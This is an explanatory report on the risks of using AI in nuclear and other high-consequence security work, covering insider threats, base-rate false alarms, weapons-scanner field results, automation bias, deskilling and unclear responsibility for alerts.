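# Risks of using AI in nuclear security and other high-consequence security work

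## What does nuclear security involve, and where does AI come in?

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and unauthorised access involving nuclear material or facilities. It covers power reactors, research reactors, fuel plants, stores of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the transport of material between them. Two related fields are nuclear safety, which deals with accidents, and safeguards, which aim to keep nuclear material out of weapons, mainly by counting it. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, point out that the demands of the three fields can conflict. For example, a locked door that keeps a saboteur out may also slow down an operator running to close a valve.

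Each state runs its own nuclear security arrangements, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, publishes guidance for them. The top document in that guidance is the 2013 *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime*. The IAEA also publishes more detailed recommendations on physical protection. According to Lackner's *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (2025), these date back to 1972, were last revised in 2010, and were being revised again in 2025. The 2010 version predates most of the AI that vendors now offer to nuclear sites.

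### How a facility stops an intruder

A physical protection system consists of the sensors, barriers, procedures and guards that detect, delay and stop an intruder. When a sensor on a fence raises an alarm, a person or a program decides what caused it, such as wind, a fox or somebody climbing. This step is called alarm assessment. Walls, doors and locks delay the intruder while guards travel to the spot.

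Physical protection at a nuclear plant depends on guards arriving before an intruder gets through the barriers. Suppose a plant's barriers hold an intruder for six minutes after the fence alarm sounds, and its guards need four minutes to arrive once called. If the operator takes 40 seconds to assess the alarm, the guards arrive after 4 minutes 40 seconds, with 80 seconds to spare. If the operator has a backlog of alarms and takes two and a half minutes, the guards arrive 30 seconds too late, even though every sensor, lock and guard did its job. Alarm assessment is therefore an obvious use for AI, but an error there could keep the guards from arriving in time.

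Nuclear security also relies on slower measures. Employers vet staff before hiring them, and supervisors watch for changes in behaviour and for signs of drink, drugs or exhaustion. Accountants track how much nuclear material is in each place and compare the records with measurements, so that gradual theft leaves a discrepancy. Computer security protects sensitive information, the operational technology that monitors or controls equipment, and the alarm and badge systems.

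Defence in depth means using several independent layers of protection, so that one failure does not defeat the whole system. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes three nested zones at US plants: an outer buffer that the owner controls, a "protected area" open only to some employees and to monitored visitors, and a "vital area" with further barriers and tighter rules. But a conference paper, *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, argues that physical barriers are not independent of one another, because they all serve detection or delay and all depend on a response. If no guards come, another fence delays an intruder by only minutes. Using one AI program to monitor every camera would add another dependency that all the layers share.

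Under the graded approach, a site needs more layers and stronger protection if an attack there would have worse consequences. A store of plutonium therefore gets far more protection than a weak radioactive source in a laboratory.

No site can prepare for every imaginable attacker, so many states define a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a facility must be able to withstand. As the IAEA's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* explains, the authorities assess intelligence and past incidents and then describe what outside attackers and insiders could do. Operators use that description to develop attack scenarios for their own site and design protection against them. Some states instead prescribe the protective measures directly.

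In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the threat that nuclear plants must be able to defend against and keeps the details secret. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, outlines the threat as a trained paramilitary force with automatic weapons and explosives, perhaps helped by an insider, and vehicle bombs on land or water. Inspectors have tested plants against this standard since 1991, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*.

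### Doel 4 and the problem of insiders

An insider is someone with authorised access who uses or could use it to steal, sabotage or help others do so. Fences and guards do little to stop insiders, as the operators of a Belgian reactor learned.

The Doel 4 reactor, near Antwerp, shut down automatically on 5 August 2014. Somebody had manually opened a valve that drains the turbine's lubricating oil into an emergency tank in case of fire. There was no fire, and nobody had ordered the valve opened. About 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*, and the turbine seized. The damage stayed in the non-nuclear part of the plant. The reactor restarted on 19 December, after 600 people had worked on the repair, according to *Doel 4*, an account by the operator, Electrabel. Cost estimates rose from 30 million euros in the first months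 to nearly 140 million, the figure the broadcaster BRF later gave for the repair and the outage together.

Belgium's regulators suspected a worker within a week, according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014). The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that investigators found no camera near the valve, a poor badge system, locks full of glue, and pumps that somebody had shut down. They also concluded that the culprit was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area. After seven years, the investigating magistrate closed the case without charging anyone.

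Insiders are hard to catch because they are allowed to be where they are, so an access check won't flag them. The political scientists Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan found that insiders committed or helped with virtually every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known. Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) quote that finding at the start of *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, their study for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. They add that the warning signs are often subtle and spread across several systems, so the guard, the personnel officer and the computer security analyst may each see only some of them.

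AI probably would not have caught the saboteur at Doel with the equipment the plant had. There was no camera at the valve, so video software would have had nothing to analyse. Badge records would have shown an authorised worker in an authorised place, so a program trained on them would have had little reason to raise an alarm. Electrabel's remedies were mostly simple. It installed many more cameras, added locks, tightened access controls and required at least two people to enter strategic areas together. The glue and the pumps are a better argument for AI. If some of that tampering happened before the sabotage at the valve, a system that combined small anomalies from different parts of the site might have given someone a reason to investigate.

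### Six groups of uses

PNNL's study defines AI as any system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions, from programs with hand-written rules to language models. Baweja and colleagues reviewed research papers, government documents and commercial products, and sorted the uses of AI against insiders into six groups. Several of them can also be used against outsiders.

| Group | What the software does | Example | Status of the example |
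| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity and document checks | Matches a person or a document to trusted records | LexisNexis software that links records about one person | On sale |
| Trustworthiness | Searches criminal, financial and job records for concerns | Automated checks on people who hold US security clearances | In use by the US government |
| Behaviour observation | Learns what is normal and flags departures from it | Darktrace software that flags unusual logins and data transfers | On sale |
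| Impairment detection | Looks for signs of fatigue, drink or drugs | A dashboard camera that warns of drowsy drivers | On sale for vehicles |
| Access control and patrols | Checks faces at doors, screens bags, patrols | A Knightscope security robot in the New York subway | Trial, ended in 2024 |
| Material accounting | Looks for odd transactions or creates practice data | IAEA models that generate artificial accounting records | In use at the IAEA |

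Most of these examples come from outside nuclear sites, and a product being on sale shows only that a site could buy it. There is little evidence of what nuclear facilities have actually installed, and much of it dates from 2025. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) describes adoption as nascent, with pilot projects and limited deployment. Verma and Williams, also writing in 2025, describe it as rapid, poorly documented and largely ungoverned.

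These accounts differ less than they seem to, because the IAEA is referring to formal deployment at power plants, while Verma and Williams also count researchers, practitioners and students who use chatbots to analyse data or summarise reports. They also include tools such as ChatOPG, which the Canadian utility Ontario Power Generation developed with Microsoft. Neither account gives separate figures for security.

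These uses of AI can still be roughly sorted by how close they are to routine use. Record matching, automated background checks and software that monitors computer networks are in ordinary use, though mostly by employers outside the nuclear sector. Video analytics for perimeters is closer to the trial stage. Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, mention an expert who led tests of commercial products against simulated intrusions. The US Transportation Security Administration has been exploring AI that reads X-ray images of luggage, which nuclear checkpoints could also use. Overall trustworthiness scores for nuclear staff and cameras that detect whether they are drunk are still proposals. Automatic detection of suspicious material transactions is at the research stage.

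PNNL's own principles don't fit some of the groups well. Baweja and colleagues hold that every one of these systems should support a human decision, but in access control, a face recognition system that opens a door makes the decision itself, and a human may review it only afterwards. They also hold that nobody should use AI to predict who will become an insider threat, because the event is so rare, the data so sparse and a false accusation so damaging. Yet they describe a trustworthiness score as reflecting how likely a person is to be "of concern", which is hard to tell apart from a prediction. They acknowledge that such scores are weak and call performance a "potentially insurmountable" obstacle.

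### What the laboratory experts want from AI

In 2025, the Office of International Nuclear Security, a US government office that helps other countries protect nuclear material, asked specialists what it should do about AI. Its task force sent them a questionnaire on useful capabilities, obstacles, acceptable levels of autonomy and the office's own role. Fifteen experts from national laboratories replied, some alone and some as a group, and the task force held two discussions with them in August. Their fields included physical and computer security, insider threats, transport, nuclear engineering and AI development.

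Three uses came out on top:

- physical security monitoring, meaning video surveillance, perimeter detection and alarm assessment, which a majority chose;
- computer security for nuclear facilities, with similar support;
- detection of insider threats, which many chose and several put first.

On the last of these, the experts cited Doel 4 as proof that badge records and camera footage are not enough. They saw AI as a way to give human decision-makers better information, and did not want it to run operations by itself. Their views on language models ranged from seeing them as useful assistants to seeing no clear use for them. They advised the office to begin with small pilot projects, and only one of the fifteen wanted it to build its own AI tools.

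The survey is a useful but small record of informed opinion. Baweja and colleagues report "a majority" and "many" without giving counts, and group answers make it unclear how many separate judgements there were. More than half of the people thanked in the paper work at one laboratory, Oak Ridge. The questions were also about how one American office should use its time, so the ranking does not show where a given plant would gain the most security for its money.

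### The case for adoption

The case for AI starts with the weaknesses of current security. Software can keep watch all night without the fatigue that affects people watching screens. It can also apply the same criteria to every applicant and compare badge records, network logs and material accounts that no single employee would read together. The surveyed experts hoped for faster detection, fewer false alarms (alarms not caused by an attack) and fewer staff hours on routine monitoring. At Ashmere, a program that cut the operator's backlog could determine whether guards arrive in time.

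Some go further and treat delay itself as a danger. Chrisma Jackson, a director at Sandia National Laboratories, said at an AI summit that "not taking a risk is a risk." Sandia Lab News' *Sandia accelerates AI innovation for nuclear deterrence* reports the remark as a message to colleagues who might be reluctant to use AI. The setting was nuclear weapons work, in which Sandia's leaders feel pressed by two rival powers and shrinking timelines.

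Some of this also applies to guarding a facility. Keeping the old system can lead to failures too, as the valve without a camera showed, and attackers will not wait until defenders feel ready. But the argument for moving quickly is weaker here. A weapons engineer can usually check a bad draft from an AI tool before anybody builds anything, while a site that relies on a program to assess alarms may not discover that it fails until an attack. This difference supports the experts' advice to adopt AI by starting small, rather than refuse it.

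### Three kinds of risk

The PNNL study on insiders lists three risks that AI brings into nuclear security: disrupted workflows, a broader attack surface and more potential for misuse. Baweja and colleagues give this list in one sentence of the introduction, citing earlier general work on AI risk, and mention ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness alongside it. Their checklists follow principles from a US government framework for managing AI risk rather than this list. The three risks are still a convenient way to divide the subject because they have different causes: the people who work with the system, the technology that comes with it, and the purposes people use it for.

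*Workflow disruption* means that a new system changes how people do their jobs, sometimes for the worse. Suppose Ashmere installs a program that sorts fence alarms, and it correctly labels nearly all of them "animal". After some months the operator stops opening the video, so when the program labels a person "animal", the operator doesn't catch the mistake.

*A wider attack surface* means more points at which an attacker can enter a system, influence it or extract something from it. Ashmere adds software that searches its material accounts for signs of theft. The software comes from a supplier, receives regular updates and learned what normal accounts look like from past records. A thief who once had to falsify the accounts could now compromise the supplier, the updates or the past records instead, to hide a theft or overwhelm the staff with false alarms.

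*Misuse* can happen even when the system works as its makers intended. A supervisor at Ashmere with a grudge against a technician uses the behaviour monitoring system to follow them around the site for weeks, looking for something to report. PNNL's checklist for such systems includes harassment, unauthorised surveillance and retribution among the dangers.

The list leaves out the simplest failure, that the system may not be good enough at its task. Baweja and colleagues discuss this separately and put it first among the challenges. So few insider cases are known that developers have to test their detectors using substitute measures, and good results on those may not carry over to a real site.

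## Why do accurate detectors still produce mostly false alarms?

A detector that does well in tests can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm if the thing it looks for is rare. Malicious insiders, intruders and smuggled weapons are all rare at nuclear sites.

Two figures describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag, so a detector with 99% specificity wrongly flags 1% of them. The chance that an alarm is real depends on both figures and on the base rate, which is the share of all examined cases that are real.

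Bayes' rule combines the three numbers. In words, the share of flags that are real equals the real flags divided by all flags, real and false. In symbols, if b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity:

share of flags that are real = (s × b) / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b))

### One insider in ten years

Suppose Ashmere, an invented nuclear plant, has 2,000 staff and one true insider a decade. The chance that a particular employee is an insider in a particular year is then 1 in 20,000, or 0.00005. Once a year, a program screens everybody with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It wrongly flags 1% of the innocent staff, or about 20 people. It also flags about 0.1 insiders a year on average, because in nine years out of ten there is nobody to find. The rule gives:

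(0.99 × 0.00005) / (0.99 × 0.00005 + 0.01 × 0.99995) ≈ 0.005

So about one flag in 200 is real. Over ten annual screens, the results look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | About 1 | Almost 0 |
| Innocent staff, counted once per screen | About 200 | About 19,800 |

Perfect sensitivity would leave all 200 false flags in place. For half of the flags to be real, the program could wrongly flag only one innocent employee in 20,000, a specificity of 99.995%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that the false alarm rate is also what limits the usefulness of software that looks for hackers.

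Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. A program that never flagged anyone at Ashmere would be right about 99.995% of the staff each year. The PNNL study on insiders mentions a machine learning program that detected anomalies in a computer model of a research reactor with 99% accuracy. Baweja and colleagues add that even a program with a high classification rate can fail when the base rate is low.

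Behaviour monitoring systems make the problem worse because they assess people far more often than once a year. If Ashmere's program scored everybody daily with the same error rates, it would produce about 20 false flags a day, or 7,300 a year. If each day's errors were independent, 97% of the innocent staff would be flagged at least once by the end of the year. In practice, the errors would probably fall on the same people repeatedly. A program that counts night work as a warning sign, for example, would keep flagging the same night workers, so fewer people would come under suspicion but each would be flagged more often.

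Daily scoring gives the program more chances to catch an insider in time. But if the insider showed signs on 30 days in the decade, the program would raise about 30 real flags and 73,000 false ones, so only about one flag in 2,500 would be real.

### The lie detector precedent

US nuclear laboratories faced this problem long before they had AI. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined the Department of Energy's use of polygraphs to screen its staff. It gives a hypothetical example of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, who take a test more accurate than the council's committee thought any real polygraph could be. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, 1,606 people would fail, 1,598 of them innocent. If it were set to flag fewer people, only 41 would fail, but eight of the 10 spies would pass.

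The committee also compared screening with criminal investigation. If half of the suspects in a case are guilty, and a fairly good test catches half of the guilty, 81% of the people it flags will be guilty. If the same test is used on a workforce with one spy per thousand people, only 0.4% of the people it flags will be spies. The National Research Council found that the base rate affects the number of innocent people flagged for each guilty one far more than the test's accuracy or threshold does. A detector's success in investigations is therefore little reason to expect the same in screening.

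The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening staff. In September 2003, the department's deputy secretary recommended keeping mandatory tests only for people with regular access to the most sensitive information. That would have cut the number of people subject to testing from more than 20,000 to about 4,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2003). Testing fewer people reduces false flags roughly in proportion, and detection suffers little if the people who could do the most damage are still tested.

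### Too few insiders to learn from

The 99% figures at Ashmere were generous, and the plant would have no way to confirm them. To show with reasonable confidence that a program catches 99% of insiders, a tester would need to run it on about 300 known insiders without a miss. At one insider a decade, Ashmere would take about 3,000 years to have that many cases. Several plants could pool their cases, but a saboteur who opens a valve leaves different traces from a thief who alters the material accounts, so there would still be few examples of each kind of attack.

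Researchers therefore rely on simulated data. The most common source is a series of artificial office records from CERT, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University. One version, described in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026), has 2,000 users, 99 of them malicious, which is about a thousand times Ashmere's base rate. A screen with 99% sensitivity and specificity would raise about 98 real flags and 20 false ones, so five flags in six would be real. At Ashmere, the same screen would produce one real flag in 200. Beadles and Cain treat the CERT data as a controlled setting for experiments and caution against using it as a stand-in for real deployment.

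More realistic simulations have the opposite problem, which is that they contain too few attacks to test a detector reliably. Another CERT version contains just one example of each attack scenario, or roughly one malicious day in 100,000 days of user activity, according to *ADSAGE* (2020). A detector that catches a single example may just have been lucky. Some test sets that aim for realism still make signs of an attack too common. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), Gelman, Hastings and Kenley made 1% of their artificial log messages signs of an insider and described this as reflecting real-world data.

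Scores also depend heavily on who built the simulation. Existing detectors averaged 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on data from *Chimera* (2025), which uses language models to imitate staff at three kinds of company. These scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of real cases caught with the share of flags that are real. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) reports that comparison and also tests ten language models on another simulated company. Models with equally good final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in how many false alarms they raised while first sorting the records. That simulated company has only three insiders, so the test is better evidence about false alarms than about how reliably these models would catch a new insider.

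### Can a weak signal still help?

One objection to PNNL's rule against predicting insider threats is that a flag can be used to set priorities without accusing anyone. A security office can review only a limited number of people, and even a weak signal can help it decide whom to review first.

The polygraph figures support this reply. Suppose the office can examine 41 of the 10,000 employees. If it picks them at random, it will find 0.04 spies on average. If it picks the 41 who failed the stricter test, it will find two. Most of the 41 are innocent either way, but using the test finds about fifty times as many spies. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a paper on computer security, similarly argues that acting on every signal is costly but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes rules for how long to wait before acting.

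The damage an insider could do is another reason to try. Baweja and colleagues quote a laboratory expert who called the problem "one of the most severe concerns to nuclear security globally." That severity justifies reviewing more innocent people for each insider found, but it doesn't make the flags more accurate. The argument for ranking people depends on what happens after someone is flagged.

In medicine, a doctor can follow a rough screening test with a better one. The National Research Council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph, and recommended that a failed test should at most trigger a detailed investigation, never a personnel decision. Programs that score trustworthiness also lack a better follow-up test. An engineer with a high risk score can't prove that they won't betray the plant next year, so a reviewer may find nothing and still hesitate to close the case. Low scores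 can also mislead managers. With the stricter polygraph threshold, eight of the ten spies passed, and managers who took a pass as clearance would have been less careful around them.

A second check would help if it relied on different evidence. Suppose Ashmere followed its annual screen with another check of equal quality whose errors were independent of the first check's errors. False flags would fall from 20 a year to 0.2, and about one in three of the remaining flags would be real. But a reviewer who reads the same badge records as the program will tend to make the same mistakes. The committee saw good theoretical reasons to combine tests this way but found no serious studies of it.

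More recent work offers some support, though only on simulated data. In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026), a detector that required several kinds of evidence raised 6.3 false alarms a day among CERT's 1,000 users, compared with 79.7 for a simpler one. At the lower rate, Ashmere would still get about 13 a day. Another detector in the same paper raised fewer than one false alarm every two days, but it caught almost none of the malicious insiders.

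The reply to PNNL is strongest when the program ranks events instead of people. If a technician enters a store at 3 a.m. without a work order, a supervisor can ask why, check the answer and close the matter. PNNL's rule permits this because it allows AI to supply information to professional evaluators. A score for how likely somebody is to become a traitor gives a supervisor nothing comparable to check, so the ban makes sense for such scores.

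### Thresholds and the alarm budget

Most detectors produce a score, and the site chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. To catch more attacks with fewer false alarms, the site needs a better detector or better information, such as a second sensor on the fence.

In practice, the threshold is limited by the alarm budget, the number of alarms that staff can handle per shift. Suppose Ashmere has 60 perimeter cameras and its software makes one decision per camera per minute, or 43,200 decisions in a 12-hour shift. With 99% specificity, it would raise about 432 false alarms even if no intruder came near the fence. If the operators can properly assess only 60 alarms in a shift, the software needs a specificity of about 99.86% to keep false alarms within that limit. Ashmere has to set the threshold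 to achieve that, then test how many intruders the software still catches by having people climb the fence. If it misses too many, the plant needs more operators or better equipment, or it should not rely on the software.

A shift can stay well within its budget of 60 and still have too many alarms at once. If an operator needs 40 seconds per alarm and four sound together in a gust of wind, the last one waits 2 minutes 40 seconds for a decision. If that one is real and the guards had only two minutes to spare, they arrive too late. The site therefore also needs a limit for short bursts, or a way to put the most worrying alarms first.

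PNNL's checklist for behaviour monitoring recommends adjustable thresholds and regular recalibration. This makes sense for cameras too, because fog, snow and long grass change the images. But every adjustment also changes the level of protection. If an operator raises the threshold after a week of storms, the detector will produce fewer false alarms but miss more intruders, perhaps without anybody having decided to accept that risk.

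Published error rates for AI at nuclear perimeters are hard to find. The PNNL survey describes an expert's warning that meaningful comparisons between commercial video software products require careful methods for measuring detection and false alarm rates, but it leaves out the results of the expert's own tests. Error rates for weapons screening are easier to find, partly because one vendor ended up in court.

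### What weapons scanners did in the field

Schools are major customers for this technology. In a survey of US school staff in spring 2026, Education Week (2026) found that 21% reported scanners that identify weapons without metal detectors, and 25% reported AI that watches camera feeds for threats or fights.

Evolv sells a walk-through scanner called Express and advertised that its AI could pick out weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of making false claims. According to the complaint, a student brought a seven-inch knife through an Express scanner in October 2022, and somebody then used it to stab another student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, which doubled the false alarm rate to 50%, according to Gizmodo's report on the court filing. That figure presumably means half of the people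 scanned, since it would be unusual for real weapons to cause half of a school's alarms.

*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the wider allegation that Evolv's scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that false positives rose as high as 50% at settings that detected them better. Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) forbids the company from making claims about detection or false alarm rates without competent and reliable evidence.

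In an earlier field test at an Ohio stadium in 2021, Evolv's scanner detected most guns but missed two very small handguns, and it detected only 58% of knives. NBC Chicago reports that Evolv released a shorter, more favourable report on the test and withheld the longer one containing these results. The FTC also alleged that Evolv had helped design the test and remove negative findings while advertising the test as independent.

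New York City tested AI-powered weapons scanners in its subway in 2024. Police made 2,749 scans at 20 stations, which produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The false alarm rate was 4.3%, but only about one alarm in eleven was real, even if every knife counts as a success. The police would not say whether the knives were illegal. The trial can't show how many weapons the scanners missed, because nobody searched the people who did not set off an alarm. To measure the miss rate, testers have to send planted weapons through the scanners at the same threshold they use to measure false alarms.

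Evolv itself has reported a higher alarm rate than the subway's. In April 2026, it said that a high school with about 3,100 students a day had a "clear rate" of 90.7%, which would leave nearly 290 students a day for staff to check. At the subway's rate, Ashmere would have to search about 86 of its 2,000 staff each day, and at the school's rate about 186. The number could be higher at a plant where people carry tools. According to the FTC's complaint, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, Express detects only metal, and harmless metal objects can set it off.

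A checkpoint can still operate with error rates like these, because a guard can check each alarm by opening the bag, which takes about a minute. Ashmere could handle 86 bag searches a day by hiring another guard or two, but it could not open 86 investigations a day into whether its own staff were planning sabotage.

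## What happens to guards, analysts and operators when AI joins the work?

Guards searching bags will find a weapon only if they still look carefully after weeks of false alarms. An AI tool can change how carefully people look, who acts on what they find and how well they cope without it. These changes can do harm even when the software performs as its supplier promised.

### One fence alarm, before and after

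On a windy night, Ashmere's fence sensors raise 180 alarms in a 12-hour shift, three times as many as its operators can properly assess. Every alarm goes to an operator, who opens the camera view, decides what moved, writes down the cause and either clears the alarm or calls the guards. The plant then installs an AI program that labels each alarm with its likely cause. The program clears the 150 alarms it labels "animal" or "weather" and passes the other 30 to the operator.

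| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the alarm first | The operator | The program |
| Who may dismiss it | The operator | The program for 150 alarms, the operator for 30 |
| What the log contains | The cause that the operator saw | The program's label, and the operator's decision on 30 alarms |
| What happens if the program fails | Not applicable | All 180 alarms go to an operator who is used to 30 |

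The program saves the operator 40 seconds on each of 150 alarms, or 100 minutes a shift, but nobody looks at those alarms. If one of them was a person climbing the fence, the program will have logged it as "animal", and a supervisor who reads the log the next morning will have no reason to doubt it. Ashmere could have the operator confirm every label, but its security would then depend on whether the operator opens the video before confirming.

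Analysts who review computer network alerts face similar changes at a faster pace. *AI for Security*, a Sandia National Laboratories presentation (Oldfield, 2022), described cyber and intelligence work with many high-consequence transactions a minute and listed a need to introduce AI without disrupting current operations.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on the system's wrong advice. Ashmere's operator might miss a climber whom the program mislabelled, or send guards after a fox that it labelled "person".

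Some of the best evidence comes from airport X-ray screening. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional screeners and analysed the results of 99. Each screener had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 534 bag images. A simulated detector drew red frames around possible explosives. It caught 75% of the bombs and wrongly flagged about 7% of the other bags.

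The researchers randomly assigned the screeners to three groups, which differed only in where the false frames appeared. One group saw them on harmless bags, another saw them on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and the third saw a mixture. Screeners' miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher when the detector had framed something else in the same bag. The misplaced frames had less effect on the detection of guns, which are easier to spot.

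The detector looked only for explosives, so its frames contained no information about knives. One possible explanation is that screeners checked the frame, decided it was wrong and stopped searching. They recognised many of the false frames, which Huegli and colleagues take as evidence against complacency. If that explanation is right, telling staff to trust the tool less would not solve the problem. An operator who correctly dismisses an alarm caused by a fox also needs the habit of checking the rest of the picture.

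Other research is mixed on how common automation bias is. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the positive results came from online workers doing tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs.

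Guards are experts with a stake in the result, so the figures for online workers probably overstate how biased guards are. But real attacks almost never happen where guards work, and experiments rarely reproduce that condition. In the airport experiment, 24% of the images contained a prohibited item. Huegli and colleagues expect wrong cues to do more harm in real screening, where such items are much rarer.

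### Alarm fatigue

After many false alarms, people may respond slowly or stop responding. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) studied 122 airport screeners using simulated detectors of varying quality. When a detector wrongly flagged 20% of harmless bags and only 30% of its alarms were correct, screeners ignored about half of its correct alarms on hard-to-spot targets. In the 2025 experiment, 60% of the alarms were correct, and screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs.

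Staff can come to doubt alarms without being tired. It is reasonable to doubt a detector that is wrong seven times out of ten, so the habit is hard to train away. Intruders are so rare that the share of real alarms at a nuclear perimeter would be far below even 30%. When fewer than half of the alarms are real, the 2020 study recommends giving staff clear instructions on how to respond. Ashmere, for example, might require staff to watch the ten seconds of video leading up to a "person" alarm before they clear it.

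Automation bias involves too much trust and alarm fatigue too little, but both can lead an operator in an alarm room to dismiss alarms. An operator who believes the "animal" labels and doubts the "person" alarms will dismiss both.

### Do people lose skill?

If a program does most of the looking, staff may get worse at looking without it. The most prominent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They switched it on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

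*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before doctors started using it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

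The study did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI or not. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in the detection rate remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal variation, other trends or a different mix of cases could also explain the result.

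A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after. The seven inexperienced doctors showed no significant change either.

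The two results are compatible, because the statistical uncertainty for the experienced Norwegian doctors still allows a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study of six doctors, even found that those who had trained with AI performed better later. Loss of skill within a few months is therefore a plausible but unproven risk.

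Some of this applies to guards. Like the doctors, an alarm operator searches moving images for something small while software marks the screen. The Polish arrangement, with the tool on one day and off another, is also more like an outage than the Norwegian one. But doctors find a growth in roughly one examination in four, while an operator may never see a real intruder. Operators learn mostly from false alarms, by telling a fox from a crouching person hundreds of times. If the software filters out the foxes, the operator loses that practice, and routine records won't show any decline because they contain no real intruders that the operator could have missed.

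Verma and Williams warn that AI could also deskill operating staff, regulators and researchers in the nuclear sector, but they present no measurements to support this. If an operator and the regulator's inspector both lost the ability to judge an alarm without software, the inspector would be less likely to notice the operator's decline.

### Unclear responsibility and a cancelled alert

Before the AI arrived, Ashmere's operator was responsible for every alarm they cleared. When the program clears an alarm, responsibility could fall on the supplier that set the threshold, the manager who accepted it or the operator who never saw the alarm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which requires a link from the system's behaviour to a person who understood and could influence it. Ashmere would not meet this condition if nobody on site knew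 how the threshold worked.

Baweja and colleagues recommend a formal policy for software that assesses trustworthiness. The policy would state who may make decisions based on the software's output and require more documentation for more severe scores. A plant could apply the same rule to fence alarms. Everyone who receives an alarm would still need to know who has the authority to act on it, as an incident at a Maryland school showed.

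Baltimore County's schools use software from the company Omnilert to search camera footage for guns. On 20 October 2025, it raised an alert about a student at Kenwood High School who was holding a snack packet. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: the software issued the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: two school safety officials and a police department facilitator reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
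- 7:17 p.m.: the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- 7:23 p.m.: the first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Police drew their guns on the student. ABC 17 News reported that he later told a television station he had wondered whether he was about to die.

The state's inspector general for education investigated and found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. Zooming in on a phone could lead someone to overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed that message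 only after police had cleared the school grounds.

The human review worked, since trained people rejected the false alarm within two minutes. But the alert also went to people who had no authority to validate or cancel it, and one of them had another way to reach the police. A police employee helped cancel the alert, but officers from the same department still responded to it 17 minutes later.

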